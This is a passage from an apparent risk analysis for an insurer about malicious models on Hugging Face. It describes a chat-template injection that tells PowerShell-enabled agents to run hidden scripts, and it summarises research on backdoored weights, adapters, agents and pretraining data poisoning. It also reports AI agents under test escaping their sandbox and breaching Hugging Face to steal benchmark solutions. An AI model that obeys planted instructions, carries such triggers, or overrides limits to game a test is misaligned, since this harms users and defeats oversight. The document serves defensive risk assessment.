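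Hugging Face disabled all 13 of the account's repositories on the same day. Only two posed as usable models. Nine were tests of a way to load a tokenizer, and the other two were for storing stolen data. JFrog found no sign of a real victim.

### The five GGUF models, November 2026

Düzgün, a researcher who publishes under the name Malspark, scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face on 26 November and found five malicious GGUF models from two accounts. By the next day, the five models had 2,428 downloads in total.

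An account called Mir2k had uploaded two of the models on 22 and 24 November. It advertised them as "uncensored" or "abliterated", terms for models altered to refuse fewer requests. Each file had a Windows remote access trojan after its last tensor. The trojan could give an attacker control of the computer, steal browser passwords, record keystrokes and use the webcam. At first, both chat templates were clean.

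On 26 November, Mir2k changed the templates so that the model would start every answer with a command. If the user copied the command into PowerShell, the command-line program in Windows, it extracted the trojan from the model file and ran it. Loading the model or chatting with it did not infect the computer.

Because of the delay, someone who reviewed only the template on 25 November would have found nothing wrong. If the company had then approved the repository by name, its next download would have included the trap. A check for extra data at the end of the file would have revealed the problem from the first day. According to KIberblick, the hub's virus scan covers only files under 2 GB. Many language models are larger, so the scan was unlikely to help.

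The second account, timdedid, published three identical copies of a small Qwen3 model, aimed at people who work in computer security. Whenever the user's latest message contained "What is", the template added a false system instruction for an agent with PowerShell access to download a script and run it in a hidden window. The attack could work only if the model followed the instruction and the agent had permission to run commands. Düzgün could not recover the script, so its purpose is unknown.

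"What is" is a surprisingly common phrase for a trigger, so the attacker may have cared more about activating it quickly than keeping it secret for long. As Düzgün notes, the method was not new, because Fogel and colleagues (2026) had already tested altered templates on 18 models and four programs for running them. The November models are evidence that attackers have started to use the method outside the laboratory.

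Press accounts differ on when Hugging Face removed the five models. Düzgün's report lists them as still online on 27 November. Faisal (2026), in *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan*, reported on 28 November that the hub had disabled all five. 黃, in the Hong Kong news article *免費本地AI藏致命木馬｜Hugging Face現5款毒模型 教你3招自保*, dates the complete removal to 29 November. KIberblick queried the hub's API that day and found all five disabled, which shows only that they were disabled by then. Hugging Face most likely acted between Düzgün's report on 27 November and Faisal's article the next day.

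The takedown did not remove copies that were hosted elsewhere or already downloaded. On 29 November, KIberblick found a timdedid model still available in Ollama's public library, with 173 downloads. The model file had the same hash as the malicious file in Düzgün's report.

### Downloads and victims

Düzgün's report explains that Hugging Face counts downloads, not people, although the report's title refers to more than 2,400 victims. ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT Inside the Model* (2026) lists 1,946 downloads for Mir2k's two models and 482 for timdedid's. Mir2k downloads from before 26 November had no trap in the template, and even with the changed template, a person had to run the command before anything happened. The models from timdedid needed an agent with the right permissions.

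The number of infected computers is therefore probably far below 2,428, although nobody has measured it. The download count rose to 2,807 by 28 November, and some of the late downloads may have come from researchers and curious readers. The count isn't a strict upper limit, because one person can download a model and copy it to every computer in an office.

| | Fake Privacy Filter | Agent-built stealer | Five GGUF models |
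|---|---|---|---|
| What had to happen after the download | The user ran a setup script on Windows | The user's program loaded the model with remote code allowed or with unsafe settings | The user ran a command from the model's answer, or an agent obeyed a hidden instruction |
| Reported downloads | About 244,000, probably inflated | No figure in ThreatRoundup's summary | 2,428 by 27 November, 2,807 by 28 November |
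| Confirmed infections | No figure | No known victims | No figure |

The useful evidence for the insurer is on its own machines. The insurer needs to know who downloaded the model, which version they received, whether they ran anything, and what their computer could access.

### Did the July 2026 breach alter anything on the hub?

In all three campaigns, Hugging Face delivered exactly what the account owners had uploaded. An intruder inside the hub could in principle replace a trustworthy publisher's files, and intruders did get into Hugging Face's internal systems in July 2026.

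The attackers were AI agents that OpenAI was testing. Help Net Security's *Hugging Face breach reignites open-weights debate, raises liability questions* (2026) explains that the test, ExploitGym, measured how well models could find and exploit software flaws. The agents escaped from their test environment and attacked Hugging Face because they expected to find the test's solutions there. OpenAI (2026) acknowledged that one of the models involved was an internal research prototype.

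The agents got in through a malicious dataset. Hugging Face wrote in its *Security incident disclosure* (16 July 2026) that the dataset had used two weaknesses in the company's automatic data processing to run code on a server. According to Elastic's summary of Hugging Face's more detailed account, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (27 July 2026), one weakness exposed files on the server, including secrets, and the other ran code through a Jinja template. The agents then stole credentials and moved into several internal groups of servers. Hugging Face had much the same problem as its users, since its server ran a stranger's code when it processed the stranger's configuration file.

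Hugging Face found no evidence that the agents had tampered with public models, datasets or Spaces, which are applications that users host on the site. It also checked its container images and published packages and found them clean. The second finding is stronger because the company reports a completed check, whereas for the first it reports only an absence of evidence. Dubach writes in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that the agents may have had the access to release an unauthorised package even if they did not release one.

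The agents read private data. According to Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, the customer content they accessed consisted of five datasets that seemed to concern ExploitGym and a related benchmark, CyberGym. Help Net Security reports that the agents extracted three partial datasets of CyberGym solutions. Both accounts can be true if the agents opened five datasets and copied parts of three.

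The agents also stored tools, command output and stolen files in two public repositories on the hub, which held 544 objects in total, according to SC Media's *Dead drops in public*. These were the agents' own working files, and nothing in the report suggests that the agents changed another publisher's model.

None of these accounts documents an altered model or dataset, and the agents had little reason to alter one if they only wanted the test solutions. Hugging Face's finding is reassuring, but it depends on the company's own records. For independent evidence, a user can compare a fresh download with a hash recorded before 9 July, when the intrusion began.

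### How common are malicious repositories?

Faisal counts 226,310 GGUF repositories in the scan, so five malicious models is a rate of about one in 45,000. The rate across all 3,273,389 repositories, about one in 655,000, is misleadingly low because most of them contain no GGUF files.

Even this figure covers only malicious GGUF models that were online on 26 November. It leaves out the fake Privacy Filter and the agent-built stealer, which Hugging Face had already removed. It also doesn't measure how many repositories contain malicious pickle files or Python scripts. The number of harmful repositories over the year must be higher, but there is no good way to calculate it from these reports.

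An unsigned, undated project called *Canary* claims to have found a higher rate, with 24 malicious templates in 185,000 GGUF models, or about one in 7,700. Its scan looked for templates that suppress content or change the model's answers, as well as ones that add hidden instructions, so it may have counted templates that Düzgün would not. Düzgün's figure deserves more weight because the report names the models and others have confirmed that they existed.

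Many more repositories contain files that could run code than files known to do harm. For example, the thousands of flagged models on Nguyen, Le and Babar's list included Hugging Face's own test model. In 2024, JFrog also found about 100 models that took hidden and unwanted actions when users loaded them, but most seemed to be harmless demonstrations by researchers or curious users (l33tdawg, 2024, *Hugging Face, the GitHub of AI, hosted code that backdoored user devices*, a copy of an Ars Technica article).

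Some malware on Hugging Face has nothing to do with AI models. TechRepublic's *Hugging Face Repositories Abused in New Android Malware Campaign* (2026) describes attackers who used the site to store thousands of variants of a malicious Android app. A count of all malware on the site would include these files, even though nobody would use them to build an AI system.

The average rate is also a poor guide for any particular company, because people don't choose models at random. The fake Privacy Filter was one repository among millions, but for several hours it topped the list that users check for new models. The insurer's risk is probably very low if it downloads a well-known model from the developer's official account and pins the version. It is much higher if employees try newly uploaded "uncensored" variants on computers that hold customer data.

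## Models whose weights carry a backdoor

A model can be dangerous even if its files contain no malicious code and its chat template is clean. An attacker can train harmful behaviour into the weights and publish the model or adapter under an attractive description. The insurer could then download a claims model in which the garage's name already triggers a recommendation to pay, even if nobody has tampered with the public dataset.

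### How an attacker trains a backdoor

Training adjusts the weights to reduce the loss, a number that measures how far the model's outputs are from the desired ones. To plant a backdoor, the attacker reduces two losses at once:

total loss = loss(x, y) + λ × loss(x′, a)

Here x is an ordinary claim and y is the correct recommendation, while x′ is the same claim with the trigger added and a is the answer the attacker wants. Both terms are averages over many examples, and λ sets how much the second term counts. Attackers often get the same effect by mixing triggered examples into the training data, in which case the share of those examples replaces λ.

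The first term is why a backdoored model passes ordinary accuracy tests. Suppose the insurer tests the model on 1,000 old claims, and one claim in 10,000 names the garage. The chance that none of the test claims contains the trigger is then about 90%. If one does, the wrong answer lowers the measured accuracy by only 0.1 percentage points and looks like an ordinary mistake. A bigger test would include more triggered claims but also more ordinary ones, so the measured accuracy would hardly change.

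An attacker who publishes a finished model has more control than one who can only slip examples into another team's dataset. The publisher chooses the whole training procedure, can measure the attack success rate before release, and can retrain the model if the backdoor is weak.

### BadNets and the stop sign

*BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) was the first work on backdoors in image classifiers, according to *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the final report of a US intelligence research programme on backdoored models. *BadNets* considers a user who pays someone else to train a network, or downloads a trained one, and accepts it if it is accurate enough on test data that the attacker has never seen.

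The main example in "BadNets" is a detector for US traffic signs. The dataset had 8,612 images, with the signs sorted into stop signs, speed-limit signs and warning signs. The trigger was a sticker about the size of a Post-it note, meant to make the network read a stop sign as a speed-limit sign. When the sticker was a yellow square, the network misread 90.3% of the stop signs this way. Its average accuracy on signs without a sticker was 89.3%, compared with 90.0% for a network trained without the backdoor.

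Some versions of the backdoor were easier to notice. When the sticker showed a bomb, accuracy on clean speed-limit signs fell from 88.3% to 76.3%. A user could have noticed the drop by comparing the network's accuracy on each type of sign with that of a version without the backdoor, but people who download a model usually don't have that version. Gu and colleagues also put a real Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed the sign. The network labelled it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence, which shows that the attack can work outside a dataset but not how reliably.

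They then simulated a user adapting the US network to Swedish signs. This user retrained the last layers on clean Swedish images and left the earlier layers, which extract shapes and colours, unchanged. The adapted network classified 74.9% of clean signs and 61.6% of signs with the trigger correctly. A network without the backdoor scored 72.7% and 70.2%, so the backdoor had survived in a much weaker form. The 25% drop mentioned in the paper's abstract comes from a version in which the attacker had amplified the neurons that respond to the trigger. That version also did worse on clean signs, at 68.3%.

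### Backdoors in agents

A backdoor can do more in a language-model agent, because the agent can act as well as answer. Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Malice in Agentland*, trained agents to leak private information when a trigger appeared. They used two standard tests: τ-Bench, where an agent handles customer-service requests with software tools, and WebArena, where it carries out tasks on websites. A triggered agent sent the customer's details or the user's goal to the attacker's server. In a τ-Bench example, it then completed the customer's request as usual.

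The attacker could insert the backdoor at three points. The first was the fine-tuning data, which consisted of recorded agent sessions. The second was the base model, which the victim downloaded with the backdoor already in it and then fine-tuned on clean data. The third was the environment in which a stronger "teacher" agent recorded sessions to train the victim's model. The attacker planted instructions in a web page or a tool's output, the teacher followed them, and its bad behaviour became training data.

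| Entry point | Attack success on τ-Bench | Attack success on WebArena |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning data | 97.1% with 100 poisoned examples (2.5%) | 99.1% with 454 poisoned examples (1%) |
| Backdoored base model, after clean fine-tuning | Above 90% | 100% |
| Teacher's environment | 100% with 200 poisoned examples (5%) | 91.7% with 1,242 poisoned examples (2.3%) |

The attack's success rate rose abruptly with the number of poisoned examples. On τ-Bench, 40 examples had no effect and 80 produced a success rate of 1%, but 100 raised it to 97%. Larger models were also more susceptible. With 5% poisoned data, a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters leaked data in 47% of triggered tasks, while versions with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters did so in nearly all of them.

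The results for the teacher's environment need careful interpretation because the trigger was the planted instruction itself, which some agents follow without any special training. Before fine-tuning, Boisvert and colleagues found success rates of 17% on τ-Bench and 41% on WebArena, so the poisoned training made an existing weakness much worse.

A developer who measured only task success would probably have been pleased with the backdoored agents. The 7-billion-parameter model completed 22.6% of the τ-Bench retail tasks before fine-tuning and 35.4% after fine-tuning with 5% poison. Clean fine-tuning reached 41.7%, so the poison may have reduced performance, though each figure is uncertain by about 2.6 points. The victim would have no clean run for comparison.

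### Adapters, quantized copies and merged models

An adapter is a convenient place to hide a backdoor because it is small, takes little compute to train, and runs on top of a base model that the user already trusts. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) notes that public hubs host hundreds of thousands of LoRA adapters, the most common type, and that users often deploy them after only a quick check. An attacker can also add a backdoor to someone else's useful adapter by simple arithmetic on the weights, without training the combined adapter further. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) tested this on 99 harmful requests. A Qwen model refused 98–99% of them with the original adapter and 9–10% once the backdoor was added. A Llama model refused at most 2% even with the original adapter, so only the Qwen result is evidence for the attack.

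Quantization stores each weight with fewer bits so that a model takes less memory, and many GGUF files are quantized. Many slightly different full-precision models round to the same quantized one, so an attacker can look for full-precision weights that behave well but turn into a harmful model after rounding. A user who tests only the full-precision version can therefore miss the harmful behavior. A simpler risk is that the person who uploads a quantized copy, often a stranger to the original developer, could alter the weights before converting them. In both cases, the insurer should test the exact file it plans to run.

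Merging combines several models or adapters by adding or averaging their weights. This can dilute a backdoor, and *Merge Hijacking* (2025) studies attackers who strengthen the backdoor beforehand to compensate. *When LoRA Betrays* (2026) measured the dilution in an image generator. A backdoor tied to an object worked in 99.8% of trials with one adapter and 91.6% with four adapters stacked. For a backdoor tied to an artistic style, the rate fell from 81.4% to 65.5%. Image quality also fell, so a user might have abandoned the combination anyway.

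### Harm that appears only in combination

Merging also lets an attacker split a backdoor into parts that are each harmless alone. Ding (2026), in *Colluding LoRA*, trained two adapters, one for imitating Shakespeare's style and one for mathematics. The training used the same two-part objective as before, but the trigger was the presence of both adapters instead of a pattern in the input. Each adapter alone performed its task and left the model's refusals intact, but the two together made the model comply with harmful requests in ordinary wording.

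On a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters, neither adapter alone produced a harmful answer on one standard set of requests. With both merged into the model, 91% or 100% of answers were harmful, depending on which automatic judge scored them. On a harder set that Ding had not used in training, the share of harmful answers rose from 12% to 69%, as scored by the stricter judge. Merging either adapter with an unrelated coding adapter did not have this effect, so the harm came from the specific pair.

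This is a serious problem for a hub, because 10,000 adapters form nearly 50 million pairs and nobody can test them all. It is much less serious for the insurer, which needs to test only the combination it plans to use. Since the merged model misbehaves without any special input, an ordinary safety test would probably catch it. The attacker also has to persuade the user to install both adapters, perhaps by presenting them as a set.

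*Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (Arif, Lou and Zheng, 2026) split the behaviour between two files around the model, without changing the model's weights. One was a wrapper, a script that prepares the model's input and formats its answer, and the other was a configuration file that the wrapper reads. The wrapper altered the answer only if the two files matched and a secret key was available when the program ran. The alterations were harmless, such as an added banner or disclaimer.

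The condition worked as designed on all 15 models, which isn't surprising because the wrapper is ordinary code that edits the answer after the model has finished. In the main test on five models, the altered text got through in 91–100% of cases without defences, and in 68–82% with any one of four defences. Some of these defences inspected only a single file or the model's output, so they could miss a condition that depended on two files.

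Such an attack is also more fragile because it needs several parts. They must all reach the same user, and a meaningful edit to the wrapper disables the hidden behaviour. The secret key is a bigger obstacle, since the attacker must get it onto the victim's machine, and anyone with that much access may have easier options. Arif and colleagues point out that signing the wrapper and configuration along with the model blocks the attack. This protects users who check for the original developer's signature, but not those who accept a bundle signed by the attacker.

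### Is a published backdoored model a practical threat?

Such a model can harm the insurer only if the insurer adopts it, the backdoor survives any further training, the trigger appears in use, and the model's output affects something that matters.

The hardest step for an attacker targeting a particular company is getting it to adopt the tampered model. A company can choose among well-known models from established developers, and has little reason to pick a stranger's. But companies don't always choose carefully. Nguyen, Le and Babar found no check of a model's origin in the code patterns they studied, and the fake Privacy Filter reached the top of Hugging Face's trending list. Reese and colleagues describe PoisonGPT, a demonstration in which researchers used a lookalike name to try to get people to download a tampered model. An attacker who doesn't care who the victim is can therefore expect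 some downloads. The insurer is most exposed when it needs something the large developers don't offer, such as its Spanish adapter.

There is fairly strong evidence that a backdoor can survive further training, but the best-known figures come from weak tests that favoured the attacker. The base models that Boisvert and colleagues fine-tuned on clean data had been poisoned at rates of 50% on τ-Bench and 25% on WebArena, far more than a backdoor needs. On τ-Bench, the clean training of the full model also used a step size one-tenth of the one used to plant the backdoor.

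Two of their other results answer much of this objection. On WebArena, the clean data came from the same source as the original training data, with the poisoned examples removed, and the attack still succeeded every time. They separately took a τ-Bench model trained on only 5% poisoned data and trained it further with reinforcement learning, rewarding it for completing clean tasks. Task success rose from 35.4% to 45.3%, while attack success stayed at almost 100%. This is probably because clean examples never contain the trigger, so the training never penalises the response to it. Reese and colleagues cite similar findings from the 2024 *Sleeper Agents* experiments, in which backdoors survived safety training and were most persistent in the largest models.

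Changing the task may weaken a backdoor more. When the agents trained on retail tasks handled airline customers instead, attack success fell from 99.7% to 82.1% for the 7-billion-parameter model with 5% poisoned training data, and from 47% to 1% for the 3-billion-parameter model.

Every success rate above comes from trials in which the researchers supplied the trigger themselves, which may be difficult in a real attack. A random string would almost never appear by chance, so the attacker would have to get it into the victim's system, and they may not know where that system is. A common word would appear in ordinary input, but it would also appear in the victim's tests, which could expose the backdoor.

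Attackers can avoid both extremes by using natural text. *LoRA-Patch* (2026) lists test backdoors that respond to a topic or a plausible phrase. Models also seem to learn natural wording more easily. In the WebArena experiments with 5% poison, a 100-token passage of ordinary prose worked as a trigger in 98.2% of trials, compared with 8.4% for a string of random-looking codes. Whether an attacker can deliver the trigger depends on the system. Anyone can send the insurer a letter that names a garage, but an outsider would struggle to get a chosen phrase into a tool that reads only internal memos.

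Finally, a model's output has no effect until a person or program acts on it. The agents in *Malice in Agentland* could leak data only because they had a tool for sending it to an outside address, which the researchers had themselves added to the web agent. Boisvert and colleagues suggest that attackers could use other actions, such as deleting data or emailing it through an approved service. They tested only one alternative, which was to send the web agent to the attacker's site. This worked in 69% of trials, but the agent then completed only 5% of its tasks, which a user would soon notice.

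The insurer's assistant needs no unusual tool to cause a loss, since its normal job is to recommend payments. An adjuster who reviews every recommendation will catch some of the bad ones, but a generous payment to a real garage may not look suspicious. If the system pays small claims automatically, the backdoor leads directly to a loss. The threat is therefore realistic for systems that use little-known models, read text from outsiders and act without review, but remote if any one of these features is missing.

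### Has anyone found one in real use?

By January 2026, Reese and colleagues knew of no case in which criminals or spies had used a hidden trigger in a model. The publicly known cases were mostly academic demonstrations or simple attempts at tampering. Their programme had also run its detection methods on models from public repositories and found no coordinated attack on widely deployed systems. The malicious models that Düzgün found in November 2026 had a hidden trigger, but it was in the chat template, not the weights.

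This record offers limited reassurance, because the same programme concluded that traditional detection methods do not work on today's large language models. A well-made backdoor could be in use undetected. Still, criminals have a plausible reason to prefer other methods. Malicious code in a model repository can steal passwords as soon as somebody runs it, while a backdoor in the weights is useful to them only if the right victim adopts the model and the trigger later appears.

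## Poisoned training data

An attacker can plant a backdoor in a model without publishing one, by placing text where an honest developer will collect it for training. In most of the experiments in the last section, the researchers added the poisoned examples to the training data themselves. A real attacker has to get the examples in from outside, and the backdoor then has to survive whatever the developer does next.

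Language models are trained in two broad stages. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token in an enormous body of text, the pretraining corpus, taken mostly from the public web. Post-training then uses much smaller, selected datasets to turn the model into an assistant or agent. Pretraining is open to more attackers because anyone can write on the web, but each page is only one of billions. The insurer doesn't pretrain models, so if somebody poisoned the corpus behind its base model, it would download the backdoor from a reputable developer, with valid hashes and signatures, and the developer might not know about it either.

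### Expired domains and timed edits

*Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) identified two ways an attacker could change training data, an ability that hundreds of earlier papers had assumed.

The first attack works on datasets that are lists of web addresses. LAION-400M, for example, pairs about 400 million image addresses with captions, and each user downloads the images separately, sometimes years after the maintainers made the list. If a website's domain name has expired in the meantime, an attacker can buy it and put different images at the old addresses. The list stays the same, so the user has no reason to be suspicious. Carlini and colleagues call this split-view poisoning, because the maintainer and the user see different content at the same address.

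For less than $60 a year, an attacker could have bought enough expired domains to control at least 0.01% of any one of the datasets that Carlini and colleagues priced, or about 40,000 images in LAION-400M. To find out whether people still downloaded these datasets, they bought six expired domains from each one and logged the requests, without serving any images. They counted more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned.

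The attacker controls the images but not the captions, so it wasn't obvious that the attack would affect a model. The researchers tested this on their own copy of LAION-400M by replacing 1,000 images whose captions suited the attack. A model trained on this copy mislabelled a chosen picture in 60% of trials. In a second test, they made an image generator's safety filter treat a harmless picture as obscene more than 90% of the time.

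Hashes stop split-view poisoning if the maintainer publishes one for each image and the user discards every image that doesn't match. Six of the datasets now include them. But websites often resize or re-encode images for reasons unrelated to an attack, which also changes their hashes. Of the 3.3 million images in one dataset from 2018, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, and 1.1 million matched their original hashes. A user who kept only the matches would have a third of the dataset, which probably explains some of users' reluctance to check.

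The second way to poison training data is to edit a Wikipedia page just before it is copied into a published snapshot, which Carlini and colleagues call frontrunning. Developers train on these snapshots rather than on the live site. Editors usually reverse vandalism within minutes, but a snapshot keeps whatever is on the page when it is copied. When Carlini and colleagues studied the English edition, the snapshot process copied articles in a fixed order and at a steady pace, so the researchers could predict when most articles would be copied to within about half an hour.

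They combined these predictions with records of how quickly editors had reversed earlier changes, and estimated that 6.5% of malicious edits would end up in the snapshot. The median for the other languages they studied was 8.2%, and the highest was 25.3%. Smaller editions are often easier targets because their snapshots are more predictable.

The researchers calculated these figures without editing any articles, and left out account blocks and limits on rapid editing. At 6.5%, an attacker would need nearly 3,900 edits in about a day to poison 250 articles. Editors would notice that, and somebody would probably warn the people who use the snapshot. A few well-timed changes to chosen articles are much more plausible. Wikipedia could hold each snapshot for a day and apply any corrections made in that time before releasing it. The researchers estimate that editors reverse about half of bad edits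 within five minutes and 90% within a day.

In 2022, Carlini and colleagues also looked for real attacks. They searched two image datasets for domains that had changed hands and now served different pictures. The only match with a new owner belonged to a domain reseller that answered every request with an advertisement. The search was careful, but it covered only those two datasets and one of the two attack methods.

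### Public comments and the probability of inclusion

Wikipedia makes up only 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, the open corpus used to train the Olmo 3 language models. Nearly all the rest comes from Common Crawl, a public archive of large parts of the web. To poison that material, an attacker needs a way to write on other people's websites, and many of those sites have comment sections.

Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how often a comment written for this purpose would reach the finished corpus. The page has to accept comments, the software that turns web pages into plain text has to keep the comment, and the page has to pass the developer's filters. The probability of inclusion is therefore a product:

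P(included) = P(page accepts comments) × P(comment captured) × P(page passes the filters)

Each factor after the first applies only to pages that passed the previous step. The researchers took saved pages from Common Crawl's December 2025 archive, replaced existing comments with their own short questions and answers, and ran the pages through the tools used for Dolma 3. They didn't post anything on real websites.

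| Step | Share that gets through |
|---|---|
| The page has a comment section | 3.4% of 181,857 pages |
| Text extraction keeps the comment | 71.9% |
| The page passes rule-based filters for length, repetition and similar features | 28.8% |
| The page passes the English-language filter | 40.4% |
| The page passes the quality filter | 47.1% |

Together, the three filters let through 5.5% of the pages. The overall probability is 0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055, or about 0.13%. An attacker who wants 250 poisoned documents in the corpus, a number from an experiment described below, would need 250 / 0.0013, or roughly 190,000 attempts.

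This estimate overstates the work by assuming that the attacker tries pages at random, including the 96.6% that have no comment section. An attacker can see which pages have one and skip the rest. That leaves about 6,300 comments, which automated software can easily post.

In another respect, the estimate overstates the attacker's chances. Graf and colleagues counted pages with comment sections, but in a separate sample of 372,883 such pages, only 23% let people post without creating an account. If the attacker could use only those, the probability of inclusion would fall to about 0.03%, and the number of random attempts would rise to around 840,000. Spam filters and moderators would raise it further, but nobody knows by how much, because testing this properly would mean spamming real websites.

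The filters gave little protection against the planted comments. Of the pages whose comments the extraction software had kept, 7.2% passed with their original comments and 5.5% with the planted ones. Graf and colleagues did not find this difference significant. The filters evaluate whole pages and mostly reject them for reasons unrelated to one added comment, so an attacker gains little from careful wording. When the researchers had a language model revise the comments over several rounds using feedback from the filters, the comments did not survive filtering significantly more often.

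Graf and colleagues point out that 0.13% of Common Crawl is more than Wikipedia's entire share of Dolma 3. But an attacker would have to try to poison every page in the crawl to reach that amount, so the comparison is a poor guide to what one group could achieve. The estimate also describes a single set of filters, which its developers have published, while most large AI companies keep theirs private.

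Some developers also have a language model rewrite web text in cleaner prose. Graf and colleagues tested this on four kinds of poison. Claims that one company's product was better than another's survived in 65% of documents, an artificial trigger attached to a harmful request in 7%, and strings of random characters in only 1%. Rewriting therefore seems to defend well against poison that depends on exact characters, but poorly against poison written as ordinary sentences.

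Advertisements did not work as a route for poisoned text, even though anyone can pay to place them on thousands of websites. Graf and colleagues examined more than a million advertising slots in Common Crawl pages and found no text advertisements. Common Crawl saves a page before its scripts run, when most slots are still empty. When the researchers loaded 10,000 pages in a real browser, most of the advertisements appeared, but inside separate frames that the text extraction doesn't read. The few slots with readable text contained automatic suggestions or stray code, none of it written by an advertiser.

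### The shorter route through a fine-tuning dataset

A contributor to the insurer's public dataset of letters only has to get past two maintainers, not a crawler or a web filter. If the maintainers accepted one letter in ten, 1,000 poisoned submissions would put 100 in the dataset, as many examples as it took to compromise the customer-service agents in *Malice in Agentland*. An attacker who takes over a maintainer's account may not need anyone's approval.

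A poisoned fine-tuning dataset reaches far fewer victims than a poisoned corpus, because it affects only the people who train on it. This smaller reach hardly matters to an attacker who wants to defraud this insurer, or insurers in general. The attacker also knows what the data is for and can write examples that resemble the claims the finished model will process.

### The 250-document result

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando et al., 2025) tested whether the success of a poisoning attack depends on the percentage of training data that is poisoned. Researchers used to describe attacks by the percentage they needed, which implied that large models are safer because 0.1% of a bigger corpus is more text than an attacker can plausibly supply.

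The researchers pretrained 72 models from scratch, in four sizes from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. Larger models normally train on more text, so the largest had more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. The researchers mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data. Each document began with ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens. The attack was meant to make the model produce gibberish whenever the phrase appeared.

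The study measured gibberish by perplexity, which is high when each token in a text is hard to predict from the ones before it. An increase of 50 after the trigger already meant visibly damaged text. With 250 poisoned documents, the increase exceeded 200 at every model size, and the models wrote normally without the trigger. The attack failed with 100 documents.

The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens. That was 0.0035% of the training data for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest, yet the attack worked on both. More clean text did not weaken the backdoor, probably because none of it contained the trigger, as in *Malice in Agentland*.

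Souly and colleagues found the same pattern with a second behaviour, a switch from English to German, which they trained into a partly pretrained model with 6.9 billion parameters. They also found it in fine-tuning, when they taught an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to answer harmful requests if a trigger was present. They varied the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples, and the attack's success still depended mostly on the number of poisoned examples. The insurer therefore can't expect to remove a backdoor by adding more of its own closed claims to the training data.

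The result is solid for what it covers, but gibberish is easy to teach and of limited use to a criminal. The researchers chose it because they could measure it directly after pretraining. They did not test whether the gibberish backdoor survived realistic post-training. When they continued training the German-switching models on clean text, that backdoor slowly weakened.

Anthropic, which took part in the study, argues that the exact number matters less to attackers than it seems to, because their main difficulty is getting any text into the corpus. An attacker who could guarantee the inclusion of one page could make it longer. This is a fair point, and it exposes a weakness in the estimate of 190,000 attempts, which ignores length. The planted comments in Graf's study averaged 37.5 words, or about 50 tokens, whereas the poisoned documents in Souly's averaged 1,680 tokens. So 250 comments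 would contain about 12,500 tokens, 3% of the 420,000 that worked. If the attack needs all 420,000, the attacker would have to make more than 6 million random attempts. Nobody has tested whether 250 short comments are enough.

### A backdoor that makes an agent run commands

A backdoor from pretraining is much more dangerous if it makes an agent take actions. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu et al., 2026) pretrained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of web text, of which 0.1% was poison. It then turned each model into an agent that writes terminal commands. The post-training used only clean data and included worked examples, pairs of better and worse answers, and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable results.

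The payload was a command that downloads a script from the attacker's server and runs it. The attacker could change the script at any time without modifying the model. An attack counted as successful if the agent wrote the command. A language model reviewed a sample of these commands and judged that nearly all of them would have run.

One of the two triggers tested was a string of unusual characters, which an attacker would have to plant in something the agent reads, such as a chat message. The other was any file path containing the word "anthropic". Such paths could occur naturally on computers at Anthropic, so the attacker wouldn't have to deliver the trigger, which is one of the main practical obstacles to using a backdoor.

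| Model size | "anthropic" path: at least one success in 32 attempts | "anthropic" path: each attempt | Rare string: at least one success in 32 attempts | Rare string: each attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 0.7% | 2.1% | 0.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 10.9% | 4.0% | 0.4% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 50.9% | 10.5% | 1.8% |

Hu and colleagues emphasise the figures of 92.7% and 10.5%. They gave the agent each request 32 times and counted the request as a success if the command appeared at least once. This measure suits an attacker who will get many chances and needs to succeed only once. For a single request, the better estimates are 50.9% for the file path, which is still alarming, and 1.8% for the rare string, which is fairly low.

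The two triggers were tested on different kinds of request, which may explain part of the gap between them. The "anthropic" paths appeared in requests to set up software, where downloading and running a script is natural. The rare string appeared in unrelated tasks such as searching for files, and the researchers had deliberately removed any that involved downloads or installation. Models trained without poison never wrote the malicious command for either set, so the poison caused the behavior. But Hu and colleagues report no test of the poisoned models on setup requests with another company's name in the path, so it is impossible to tell how much of the 92.7% depends on the word "anthropic" and how much on being asked to set something up.

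On the clean requests tested, the poisoned agents almost never wrote the command, and the highest rate after post-training was 0.06% of attempts. Their general ability was also normal. The poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on standard tests after pretraining, compared with 58.3% for the clean model.

The attack's success rate depended heavily on the form of the poisoned documents. Some imitated conversations in which an agent saw the trigger and gave the command. Others resembled ordinary technical writing and stated the link between trigger and command as fact. At 4 billion parameters, the imitation conversations produced a success rate of only 3.2% with the file path, even counting any success in 32 attempts. The plain statements produced the 92.7% rate. A developer who searches the corpus for suspicious chat transcripts would therefore be looking for the less effective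 form of the attack.

### How much poison the agent attack needed

In the two pretraining experiments, Souly and colleagues needed about 420,000 tokens of poison, while Hu and colleagues used 100 million (0.1% of 100 billion), nearly 240 times as much. Hu's documents averaged about 200 tokens, so this is roughly 500,000 documents.

An attacker would struggle to place that many. At the inclusion rate from Graf's study, the attacker would need about 380 million random attempts, or more than 12 million comments on pages known to have a comment section. Website owners and crawl operators would have many opportunities to notice such an enormous spam campaign.

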